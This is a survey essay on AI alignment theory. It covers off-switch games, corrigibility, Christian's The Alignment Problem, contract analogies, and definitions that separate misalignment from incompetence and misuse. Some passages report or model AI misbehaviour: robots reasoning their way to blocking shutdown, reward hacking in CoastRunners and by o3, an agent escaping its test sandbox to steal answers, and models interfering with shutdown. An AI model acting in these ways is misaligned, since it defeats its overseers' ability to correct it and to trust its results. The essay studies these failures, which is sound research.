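gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot's gain from deferring is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. So deferring can be better than acting even when the robot expects the action to be good. In Quanta's version of the game, a robot must decide whether to book an expensive hotel room that could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to its owner, with an average of +10. If every value is equally likely, booking at once has an expected value of 10, while asking first has an expected value of 18.

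People make mistakes. If the human in the first example makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e, or 6 − 14e. This falls below zero once e passes about 0.43, and the robot then does better to switch itself off. In the hotel example, deferring is worth 18 − 26e and the alternative is worth 10, so asking is the worse choice once e passes about 0.31. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but they reached a similar conclusion. For example, they say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer an off switch to an unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool.

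A robot built on the standard model is certain of its objective. Suppose it is certain that an action is worth +10. Acting at once is then worth 10, and deferring is worth 10(1 − e), where e is the chance that the human wrongly blocks the action. Deferring therefore never gains the robot anything, and it loses value if the human is fallible. The robot would make the same calculation if the action were really worth −20, because it would still be certain that the value was +10.

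Designers can't solve this by making a robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The game also assumes that questions don't burden the human. If the time and annoyance of each question reduced the human's payoff by more than 6, the robot in the first example would do better not to ask. Later models, such as the one in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), include this kind of burden.

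### When the machine has learned all it can

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the human wants only by waiting to see whether she uses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. MIRI's objection, which it calls the problem of fully updated deference, is based on this possibility.

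The first example illustrates the objection. Suppose the robot could block the switch, study the human, and find out for certain what the action is worth to her. It would then act only in the good case, for an expected value of 6, the same as deferring to a perfect human. If she makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, deferring has an expected value of only 4.6, so blocking the switch is better. A robot that can foresee this has a reason to protect itself even while it is still uncertain.

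This may do no harm if the robot ends up with the right idea of what people want, but it is a problem if the robot ends up with the wrong one. Astral Codex Ten describes an imaginary AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It doesn't know the colour, so people hope that it will let them switch it off. It asks them, they answer "red", and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips. The AI was uncertain about the colour but never about whether people wanted paperclips.

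Russell replied that MIRI's example assumes its conclusion. A well-designed machine would start with a wide range of hypotheses about what people want and narrow it gradually. It could become certain that people want paperclips only if it had given every other possibility a probability of zero from the start. He also thinks a small error might be tolerable. If the machine's final estimate of our preferences gave us 99.9% of what a perfect one would, we would probably still be much better off than without its help.

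Yudkowsky answered that a machine can stop deferring before it is certain, as soon as it expects that further evidence won't be worth collecting. He also expects that any learning rule people currently know how to write would lead to a conclusion so far from human values that acting on it would destroy everything we care about. Even a perfect rule, he argues, would produce a sovereign that doesn't let us correct it.

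According to Astral Codex Ten, Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of our preferences that nobody can correct. Russell is right that the paperclip example assumes a machine that considers an extremely narrow set of hypotheses. People give abundant evidence that they don't want to die, and a machine that considered a wider range would have to be badly built to miss it. But Yudkowsky is right that uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee that a machine will accept correction, because the machine has to be uncertain about the particular thing its designers got wrong.

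An ordinary programming error could make a robot ignore human advice, even if the robot is uncertain about human preferences, as Russell recommends. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes such a robot choosing between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value is correct and advises the robot. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, which makes the robot value the −50 outcome at +54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever she says, because it values both possible outcomes at 2 or more. She therefore gets −50 in 5% of cases, which lowers her average result by 2.5. She gets at most 2 in any other case, so her average is negative whatever advice she gives.

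Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. Carey gets a positive average of 0.9 by hard-coding the robot to shut down on command, but that fails if the robot can bypass the point where the human gives the command. We want an off switch mainly for when something else has gone wrong. But in Russell's scheme, whether the robot obeys the switch depends on its model of our preferences, which may itself contain the fault.

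### People who are irrational, and people who disagree

To learn preferences from behaviour, a machine needs a theory of how the two are related. Suppose a man refuses a medicine that would help him. He may dislike its side effects, or he may have misunderstood the leaflet, and the refusal alone doesn't show which. Scott Alexander gives another example on Astral Codex Ten. He spent a day rewriting his post while frowning and occasionally cursing the keyboard, and he asks whether this means he prefers to spend his days that way. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the usual theories, such as the assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones, are much simpler than real human behaviour, so conclusions based on them may be wrong.

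Russell accepts that people behave so irrationally that it may be very hard to infer their preferences from what they do. He thinks progress will require a better understanding of psychology. Preferences also change, so a machine can satisfy them by changing people to want things that are easier to provide. Russell suggests that machines should learn our "meta-preferences", meaning our views about which ways of changing our preferences are acceptable. A person might welcome a music teacher's influence on her taste, for example, but not an advertiser's. This seems sensible, but a machine would have to infer these views from the same irrational behaviour.

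Different people also want different things. If everyone had an assistant that served only its owner, selfish people would do best. Laws might not restrain these assistants, since a very capable one could find loopholes. If an assistant weighed everyone's preferences equally, it might leave its owner and go help people in greater need, for example in Somalia. Russell calls this the "Somalia problem". People probably wouldn't buy such an assistant.

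According to the reader's summary, Russell favours taking everyone's preferences into account, even immoral ones, because otherwise a programmer would impose her own ideals. But he told Quanta that he thinks programmers could give harmful preferences less weight. Somebody would then have to decide which preferences are harmful, so programmers would again be imposing their own ideals. Russell doesn't claim to have solved this problem, and it doesn't arise in the game with one robot and one human.

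### When the machine and the human see different things

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant to her decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, again with Russell as a co-author, dropped this assumption. In their main example, a woman wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that works on only one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only the AI knows which. Running the code is worth:

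| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she can't tell which code it has. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. This policy is worth 1 on average over all four cases. The best policy, worth 1.75, is for the AI to run the old code without asking and to ask only about the new code. Although she is perfectly rational and the AI shares her interests exactly, it does better by sometimes acting without asking her.

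Garber and colleagues show that the AI can always defer without loss if it can tell her everything it observes. But giving her only some more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions, showing her the full version number instead of only the first digit raises the best achievable result from 1 to 4/3, but the AI, which previously asked about both kinds of code, then runs one kind without asking. Letting the AI send a limited number of messages can also reduce how often it defers.

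In these examples, the human benefits when the machine bypasses her. But a misaligned system would also act without permission, and an overseer may not be able to tell which kind of system she is dealing with. A machine much more capable than people would often know things they didn't, so this problem could arise frequently in the situations Russell worries about most.

### How well the diagnosis fits language models

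Russell published his book before chatbots became popular, and nobody gives a chatbot a single explicit objective of the sort he had in mind. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that fine-tuning on human ratings does give a chatbot a reward, but developers also limit how far the model can drift from its earlier behaviour. This fine-tuning resembles Russell's third principle because the reward comes from human behaviour.

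This kind of training mostly lacks the second principle. *AssistanceZero* (2025) points out that it doesn't encourage a model to stay uncertain about what a user wants. It rewards single answers that raters like, which discourages clarifying questions. Developers also use other kinds of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, mentions reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model might earn a reward when software confirms its answer to a mathematics problem. This is much closer to the standard model. CHAI's *Our Research* still describes current AI as maximising a proxy, "whether that's clicks, dollars, or correct predictions."

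This describes how developers train the models better than it describes the trained models. Russell imagined a machine that pursues the objective its designers gave it, but a language model may have learned a different goal, or none. It is also unlikely to take instructions as literally as the god took Midas's wish. The gorilla problem remains wherever a machine's goals come from, because it concerns machines too capable for us to correct.

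Some evidence suggests that the joke about the coffee applies to language models too. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites tests in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. It also warns that in its own simpler test, a model's choice to keep running doesn't show that it has a motive to preserve itself.

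It is unclear how developers could apply Russell's remedy to these models. Astral Codex Ten objected that deep learning, which trains large neural networks by trial and correction, gives developers no obvious place to insert uncertainty about human preferences. Developers can reward a model for asking permission, but this doesn't ensure that it asks because it is unsure what people want. Russell replied that the objection applies only to systems based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program. The objection still applies to today's leading models, which rely on deep learning.

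*AssistanceZero* offers some hope because it used deep learning to train an assistant that has to work out what a player is trying to build in Minecraft. *The Oversight Game* (2025) puts the number of possible goals at more than 10⁴⁰⁰. *AssistanceZero* also outlines how developers might train language models in a similar way. But the method needs an accurate model of how people respond to the assistant, and people are much harder to predict in ordinary life than in Minecraft.

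Russell doesn't think governments should wait for developers to solve these problems. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 after tests showed it was deceptive. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. InternetUA reports that he wants states to certify AI models before companies can sell them, as they do with passenger aircraft.

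## Christian's view that present and future failures are one problem

Most of *The Alignment Problem* is about machine learning systems that people had already built, rather than the superhuman machines that Bostrom and Russell had warned about. Its first third is about harms that such systems were already causing. *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning* (Polhemus, 2020), a notice from Christian's old university department, presented it as a book about "ethical and even existential risks". Christian covers both kinds of risk because he thinks that a biased program and a dangerous superintelligence go wrong in much the same way.

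### What the book contains

One of the book's three parts, "Prophecy", is about systems that classify and predict, such as parole risk scores, programs that screen job applications, and language models that absorb stereotypes from their training text. One example is Google Photos, which labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015. A reader's review, *[Book Review] “The Alignment Problem” by Brian Christian*, repeats the book's report that Google still had the "gorilla" label manually disabled three years later. This part also explains methods for seeing what a neural network has learned.

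In "Agency", which is about reinforcement learning, Christian describes the alignment problem as a question about rewards. Given the behaviour we want, he asks, "how do we structure the environment's rewards to bring that behavior about?" One of his favourite examples is a program that Danish researchers trained in the 1990s to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. It would hardly ever get there by chance, so they also gave it points for moving closer, and it learned to ride in circles. Suppose the bonus was one point per metre. A lap that went ten metres towards the destination and ten metres back would earn ten points, and the program could repeat the lap indefinitely. If it also lost a point for each metre it rode away, each lap would earn nothing. That would close this loophole, but Christian agrees that such repairs are like a game of whack-a-mole.

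"Normativity" is about teaching machines what people want without writing it all down. In one experiment, people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip in about an hour by choosing which of two movements looked more like one. This part also covers inverse reinforcement learning and the idea that a machine should treat even a written reward only as evidence of what its designer wanted. Alex Turner's method is meant to prevent damage that nobody thought to forbid. Before acting, the machine checks whether it could still achieve a few randomly chosen goals afterwards. Christian says this works well in small simulated worlds, but that it is far from obvious how to use it in the real world.

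### "Part of the same project"

In Wiblin and Harris's podcast interview *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (2021), Christian said that when he started his book in 2016, some researchers worked on the safety of advanced AI, while others worked on fairness, accountability and transparency in systems already in use. Bostrom had warned about future systems, and Cathy O'Neil had warned about present ones in *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Christian suspected that both groups were "part of the same project" of making machine learning systems do what we want. He thought this applied to both a parole classifier with six adjustable numbers and a language model with 100 billion.

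When Christian suggested to people that present and future AI failures are one problem, about half disagreed. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, agreed and told him the problems were closely related "even at a technical level". By 2021 Christian thought more people had come round to his view than had abandoned it. Both estimates are his impressions rather than survey results. He interviewed about 100 people for the book, and he wasn't keen to include those who thought general AI was a century away.

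The two problems have some technical overlap. Christian points out that Facebook used the same kind of neural network to decide when to send notifications as the AI company DeepMind had used to play Atari games. In his comparison, Facebook's users are in the position of the game.

His reasoning applies to much simpler systems too. People tell a system what they want by writing a score or supplying examples, neither of which captures everything they care about. The system learns something that fits the score or examples, and the difference between that and what people wanted appears in a situation they hadn't considered. For example, OpenAI wanted a robot to move an object to a particular place, but the robot moved it to where it looked right from the camera's angle. Christian doesn't count this as deception, because nobody had given the robot an example of an object that looked correctly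 placed but wasn't.

The researchers in the bicycle and robot cases found the faults in the laboratory. When a company finds a fault only after releasing its product, as Google did, the fault has already harmed other people.

Christian chose to tell stories in the book rather than argue for his view explicitly, hoping that readers would be drawn to the conclusion themselves. He calls the first third "an on-ramp". Readers first learn that a program trained on the wrong data can help put someone in jail, and the book then moves gently towards "that sort of thing but worse". This makes the future danger easier to imagine, but a reader could believe every story and still doubt that present and future failures have the same cause.

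### The analogy with incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), published two years before the book, offered a theory of why such failures are so common. The paper calls an AI misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from "the true welfare of relevant humans", who may include its designer, its users and other people it affects. By this definition, the problems of fairness and bias "are fundamentally alignment problems", and so is the problem of getting a machine to accept an off switch.

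Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, and economists have long known that people can rarely write one. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 may not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. Drafters can't think of everything, and covering every case they do think of would cost too much. They also leave out things that a court couldn't verify. AI designers have similar limits, except that they leave out things that no known technique can teach a machine. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should plan for them.

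Contracts between people work anyway, because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose an employer pays a woman for each box she carries across a room, and a vase is in her path. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase. She knows she might have to pay for it or lose her job if she broke it, and she would probably feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has none of these reasons to avoid the vase.

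Adding a rule against breaking vases wouldn't be enough, because if the boxes held medical equipment that injured people needed urgently, the worker should probably let the vase break. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think a machine must be able to consult norms outside its reward function, as the worker does. Language models have since learned many of these norms, though they may not follow them.

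The analogy also suggests that designers should sometimes reward a measurable task less. Suppose a teacher divides ten hours a week equally between test practice and creative problem-solving, and has no preference between them. Even a small bonus for test scores gives her a reason to spend all ten hours on test practice, so a fixed salary may be better for her pupils. Similarly, a self-driving car might need a weaker reward for speed if its designers can only roughly measure how well it accommodates other drivers.

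Another suggestion is to reward a system for the wider results of its work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask whether a photo-tagging program should also be rewarded for advertising revenue and penalised for bad publicity, since Google probably lost revenue and got bad publicity when its program called people gorillas. This would help only when a harm also hurts the company. A program could still mistreat a group too small or too poor to affect the company's revenue.

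Unlike a worker, whose employer has to give her a reason to put his interests ahead of her own, a machine starts, in principle, with only the goals its designers give it. A conflict arises only because those goals differ from what people want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "weakly strategic" if it scores well on its own reward at people's expense, and many existing systems fit that description. A "strongly strategic" system might also rewrite its reward, alter its hardware or manipulate people. They describe their conclusions about strongly strategic systems as "more speculative".

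In the vase example, the worker is careful partly because other people can punish her. Nobody could fine or dismiss a superintelligence that had escaped human control. It would avoid breaking the vase only if its own goals gave it a reason to, so law and custom could no longer make up for what its designers left out of those goals.

### Whether the failures share a cause and a remedy

Christian's description fits many kinds of failure, including some that have nothing to do with AI. He told Wiblin that climate change and inequality are alignment problems too, because societies maximise profit or economic output while things those measures leave out, such as the sea level, get worse. He described this as "maybe more than analogous" to reinforcement learning.

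Wiblin objected that people have long known that maximising profit damages the climate, and that the damage continues because some groups benefit from it and the majority can't coordinate to stop them. Christian called this "totally fair" and added that such conflicts would probably affect advanced AI as well.

He was right to concede the point, and it applies to AI systems in use now. A court might keep a biased risk score because replacing it would be expensive, or because the people it harms have little influence. Bostrom's superintelligence would keep its bad goal because it could stop anyone from changing it. Both systems pursue the wrong thing, but better methods for specifying goals might not make the court more willing to replace its score, and public pressure would not change the goal of a machine that had already taken control.

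The same description can also cover different technical faults. The reviewer attributes Google's error to a shortage of Black people in the training photographs. A commenter under the review cites an article by a former Google manager, who wrote that the photographs included people of all races. The commenter thinks the system could not have ranked this mistake as so much worse than others without some information about the history of racism. More photographs of Black people would have helped if the reviewer is right, but if the commenter is right, Google needed an objective that penalized some mistakes far more than others, or a separate rule such as the one it apparently adopted.

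The hope for a shared remedy relies partly on Christian's expectation that advanced AI would grow gradually out of familiar machine learning, so that researchers could keep aligning each new system as it appeared. He was right about the technology, since today's leading models are still large neural networks, but that doesn't guarantee that researchers can keep aligning them. Paul Christiano, who worked on the backflip experiment, considered the same possibility in a 2016 essay, which Morgan S (2026) revisited in *Prosaic AI alignment*. Christiano thought that if people built general AI without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, they wouldn't know how to align it and wouldn't necessarily learn how while building it.

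In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published in November (Patel, 2026), Christiano says that fixing reward hacks will help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting us control superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed in an interview that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that we lack compelling evidence that they will survive the transition from human-level to superhuman systems. Both views allow that today's fixes could be useful, or even necessary, but not enough.

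### What Christian has said about superhuman systems

In 2021 Christian didn't share MIRI's expectation of a sudden leap in AI ability, or its view that nobody could make current methods safe. He thought the evidence suggested that researchers could align present-day systems. But because so much was at stake, he wanted several hundred people to work on the futures that worried MIRI, which then had about 25 staff.

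Christian also thought that AI safety researchers might be ready to stop using the paperclip maximiser as an example, because they now had plenty of real failures to cite. Those failures are better evidence than the paperclip story that objectives go wrong. But the story is also about a machine that people can't correct, and the bicycle program and the photo labels provide no evidence about such a machine.

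Christian was, for the time being, more worried about what he called "bullshit" than about deception. To lie, a system needs some idea of what its listener believes, whereas a bullshitter just says whatever works. He expected deception to come eventually, but only after a "long slog" through simpler failures. Deception took about five years to become serious enough to stop a major release, when OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra.

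Hamilton (2024), in *The Human Implications of AI with Brian Christian*, asked Christian whether alignment was still possible. He said that Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns partly from a written set of principles, and fine-tuning on human ratings had both worked better than he would have imagined a couple of years earlier. He added that we don't know how well they will work on more capable models. He also asked whose values developers are aligning these systems to, a question he considers political and inseparable from the technical work.

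Christian has since become an alignment researcher, and in 2026 he joined CHAI, Russell's research centre, as a research fellow. He co-wrote *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). A reward model predicts which answers human raters will prefer. If it inherits biases from its earlier training on text, the tool that developers use to align a chatbot is itself biased. This supports Christian's claim that bias and alignment overlap at a technical level, although a leaning towards certain values isn't necessarily discrimination against a group of people.

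Another of his papers applies the same way of thinking to a much more capable system. Scientific American reports that during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, an AI agent escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get the hidden answers. Christian's website lists a publication whose title calls the test's "binary performance metric" an "unexamined cause" of the incident. A binary metric gives full credit for success and none for anything else, so an honest near miss scores no better than doing nothing. A better metric might have given the agent less reason to cheat, but it wouldn't have closed the agent's escape route.

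## How to tell misalignment from incompetence, misuse and careless deployment

The break-in at Hugging Face had more than one cause. The test environment had an escape route, and, as Scientific American reported, OpenAI had also loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacks to see everything its models could do. The agents may also have had the wrong goals, but the damage alone doesn't prove it, because a system with good goals can still do harm through incompetence or misuse. To tell these causes apart, we need a definition of misalignment and a way to check whether a failure fits it.

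### Trying to do what people want

Paul Christiano's definition of alignment, one of the narrowest, counts an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Researchers call this intent alignment. It concerns a system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. Suppose an assistant buys its owner apples because it thinks she likes them, when she prefers oranges. The assistant is mistaken about her preference but still aligned, because it was trying to get her what she wanted.

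Christiano admits that "trying" is a vague word for what software does. The philosopher Leonard Dung offers a definition that is easier to apply in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (2023). Dung says that a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. Attributing a goal usually helps when the system aims for some state in many situations and returns to it after a disturbance. A system is misaligned if it doesn't pursue the goals its designers want it to pursue.

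Dung separates this technical problem from Bostrom's control problem and the problem of beneficial AI. The control problem is wider, because people could also solve it by restraining a system with the wrong goals, just as I can threaten someone into doing what I want without making him share my goals. The problem of beneficial AI is how to make AI good for the world. Solving the technical problem wouldn't be enough to do this, because designers can have malicious aims.

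Both good and bad results can mislead us about a system's goal. Dung describes a simple chess program that loses to mediocre opponents. Its goal is to win, as its designer intended, but it plays badly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions the opposite case, in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right. As long as the coin stays there, it behaves just like an agent whose goal is to get the coin.

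Christiano judges whether a system is aligned by its operator's wishes and Dung by its designers' wishes, so they can reach different conclusions about the same system. For example, a chatbot that refuses to tell a user how to build a bomb is doing what its designers want, but it isn't trying to do what its operator wants if we count the user as its operator.

### Three things people align

Jha and colleagues think no single ideal unites everything researchers now call alignment. They describe three ideals, which differ in what people are trying to align and what they are aligning it to.

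The ideal called task reliability compares a system's measurable behaviour with its developers' intentions. By this standard, a system is misaligned to the extent that its output is worse, in any respect, than the most competent output possible. This covers the untruthful and unhelpful language models that OpenAI complained about, as well as any program that does its task poorly.

Social judiciousness compares deployed systems, in the settings where people use them, with an outside moral standard. By this ideal, a system is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society, whether the cause is unrepresentative training data, a powerful person's bad intentions, or a company's careless release of an unreliable product. It therefore counts misuse and careless deployment as misalignment, while Dung's definition leaves them out.

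The aim of takeover avoidance is to give very capable future systems optimisation targets that don't lead to a takeover. Jha and colleagues define a system as misaligned in this sense if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world."

The ideals also differ in how they treat greater ability, which can be a remedy under one and a danger under another. An AI can take over only if it is highly competent, whereas a predictive policing model may do harm because it has learned shallow associations. Social judiciousness covers both kinds of harm.

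### Ruling out a lack of ability

Dung's definition requires a way to tell a system with the wrong goal from one that lacks skill. His main example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives players points for hitting targets along the course, not for making progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on the game's score, assuming that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but on average the agent scored 20% higher than human players.

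Dung gives three reasons to think that a failure isn't due to a lack of ability, which work as tests:

- **Difficulty:** the behaviour people wanted is no harder than what the system already does.
- **Comparison:** less capable systems sometimes behave better, and the more capable system behaves worse because of its ability.
- **Prompting:** a small change to the instructions brings out the right behaviour. This applies only to language models.

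The boat passes the difficulty test, since racing normally is easier than finding the loop that earns the most points. It also passes the comparison test, because a weaker agent might have missed the loop and raced instead. But METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by a nonprofit that tests AI models, suggests that cases like this one could still reflect a limit on ability. The agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played, so it couldn't have known that it was cheating. The agent couldn't understand that OpenAI wanted it to race, but it was able to race, and only that ability matters for Dung's definition.

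Dung's other example is ChatGPT, which in January 2023 insisted that 47 is larger than 64. He argues that such falsehoods are misalignment too. The difficulty test is weaker here, because what is easy for people may be hard for a machine. For example, a model can write fluently about a photograph and still miscount the objects in it.

To support the prompting test, Dung cites evidence that GPT-3 reasoned better when the prompt asked it to think step by step. He concludes that it already had the knowledge and hadn't been trying to use it. This doesn't quite follow, because asking for steps also lets a model work through the problem in writing, and the improvement may come from that extra working rather than from a change in what it is trying to do. Similarly, a student who can do long division on paper but not in her head isn't being lazy when she gets the mental version wrong.

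Failing the prompting test doesn't prove that a system lacks ability either. METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program, and o3 wrote one that found the correct answer stored by the scoring system and returned it. When asked whether its plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times. On another task, METR tried adding either an instruction not to cheat or an instruction to solve the problem as intended, and ran each version 20 times. The instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. On some tasks o3 consistently said that its cheating was what the user wanted, so a lack of understanding may explain some of its behaviour but not all.

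Newer evidence shows that ability and alignment can vary separately. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested agents on computer tasks with extra instructions planted in their surroundings, some useful for the task and some distracting. GPT-5.5 was the most capable model but had a comparatively low alignment score, while Claude Opus 4.7's score was much closer to its ability. Agents most often failed by following useful and distracting instructions alike. This evidence is weaker than the comparison test requires because the two models come from different companies and had different training, so GPT-5.5's ability may have had nothing to do with its lower score.

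*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) controlled for ability with a shopping task that all 14 models could do about equally well, but their alignment scores still varied almost threefold. On two harder sets of tasks, 39% of the variation between models was unrelated to ability. However, the paper used "alignment" to mean working out which task the user wanted. Christiano would count a bad guess as a mistake, like buying apples for someone who prefers oranges, so these scores don't measure intent alignment.

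A chatbot that states a falsehood may be unable to give the right answer but still able to say that it doesn't know, so both abilities need checking. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) asked Qwen3-32B each question several times and counted a question as solvable if more than half of the answers were right. The model answered a question it couldn't solve in 20% of cases and refused one it could solve in only 3.4%. If it can't tell which questions are beyond it, answering them shows a lack of ability. If it can tell but answers anyway, perhaps because training rewarded confident answers, Dung would call it misaligned. He cites studies in which a model's internal activity matched the truth better than its answers did, which supports the second explanation. But researchers may be able to extract information from a model that it can't use when it answers.

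### Asking the same question many times

Another way to investigate a failure is to see whether it happens again. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One system always says 7, while another says 7 half the time and 13 the other half. In both cases the average squared error is 9. We can split this error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a system's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter. If the right answer is 10, a system that always answers 7 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so all its error comes from bias. A system whose answers scatter but average 10 has no bias, so all its error comes from variance.

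In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving incoherently. They generally ran each question at least 30 times on models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. In one family of models, larger versions were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

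This is useful because a goal, as defined here, is a state that a system reliably brings about. A failure that disappears when someone runs the system again is poor evidence of a wrong goal. But a consistent failure doesn't prove that the goal is wrong, since the system that always says 7 might have learned a wrong fact. Inconsistent results don't rule out a bad goal either. A burglar who manages to break into only some houses was still trying to rob the others. Much more capable models have also come out since Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments.

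### When the fault lies with people

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts risks mainly by who, if anyone, has bad intentions. In misuse, a user deliberately gets a system to do harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly does harm that the developer didn't intend. A mistake is harm the system didn't know it would cause. For example, an AI running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from many people, organisations or systems interacting, with no single one at fault.

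The distinction between misalignment and mistakes depends heavily on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly. It includes a system with an "instinctive" bias, and one whose training has taught it that a harmful act is good. The distinction is therefore less clear than it first appears.

Misuse usually requires a fair amount of alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* that people can't use a powerful AI to carry out their plans unless it reliably does what they want. For example, a fraudster needs a voice-cloning tool that says what he typed, so better intent alignment would make the tool more useful to him.

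Careless deployment is different again because it can cause harm that nobody wants. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers can reduce the risk from mistakes by releasing systems in stages and keeping them out of extremely high-stakes situations. An operator who ignores this advice may be to blame for the harm even if the system's goals are perfect.

Imagining one change at a time helps identify what caused a particular harm. If an honest person had used the voice-cloning tool, there would have been no fraud. If OpenAI had watched the boat more carefully, it would still have gone in circles, though someone could have stopped it sooner. At Hugging Face, better isolation would have prevented the break-in, but so would agents that stayed within their task. Careless deployment and misalignment can both contribute to the same harm, and Shah and colleagues say that many real cases will be mixtures.

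Whether a harm counts as misalignment also depends on when people decide what they wanted. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that almost any harm can look "unintended" afterwards, so misalignment could become a catch-all explanation for failure. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later did severe harm, judging by results would make that AI misaligned, even though it had done just what people wanted at the time. Großmann would rather define the intention in advance, much as courts in negligence cases consider what a person could have known when she acted. The boat meets this standard because OpenAI had put CoastRunners in a set of tests for racing games, so it clearly wanted the agent to race before it saw the agent circling.

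### Strategic and agnostic misalignment

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) argue in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* that the usual definition of misalignment is so broad that every technology would count as unsafe. Self-driving cars that work perfectly might put drivers out of work and cause social unrest, but so might many machines that don't use AI. The three researchers propose worrying instead about strategic misalignment, in which a learner changes the world while it is learning so that it scores better. In agnostic misalignment, the system only learns about the world as it is, and the harm comes later as a side effect. Their example is a film recommender that learns from viewing records and turns out to encourage binge-watching.

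A hypothetical example of strategic misalignment involves millions of self-driving cars that keep learning on real roads. The cars are rewarded for avoiding accidents, driving at the legal speed and giving a smooth ride. One day they all stop, and the confused passengers get out. The cars then lock their doors and drive along the highway at exactly the legal speed, with nobody inside to disrupt them. They score extremely well because the designers forgot to reward them for carrying people.

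Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues separate strategic from non-strategic learners using a "buffered environment", such as a simulator, which keeps the learner away from the real world. A learner is non-strategic if it learns in this environment and almost always behaves acceptably there. They prove that learning from a fixed set of data is non-strategic. For example, a program that learns from arrest records can change its predictions but not the records, so it can't improve its score by changing the world.

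The proof depends heavily on the definition applying to the state of the world and not to the system's output. A system that produces badly biased risk scores would therefore count as "non-strategic". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wouldn't see this as a flaw, because they wanted to isolate deliberate manipulation, but it means that a non-strategic system can still be harmful.

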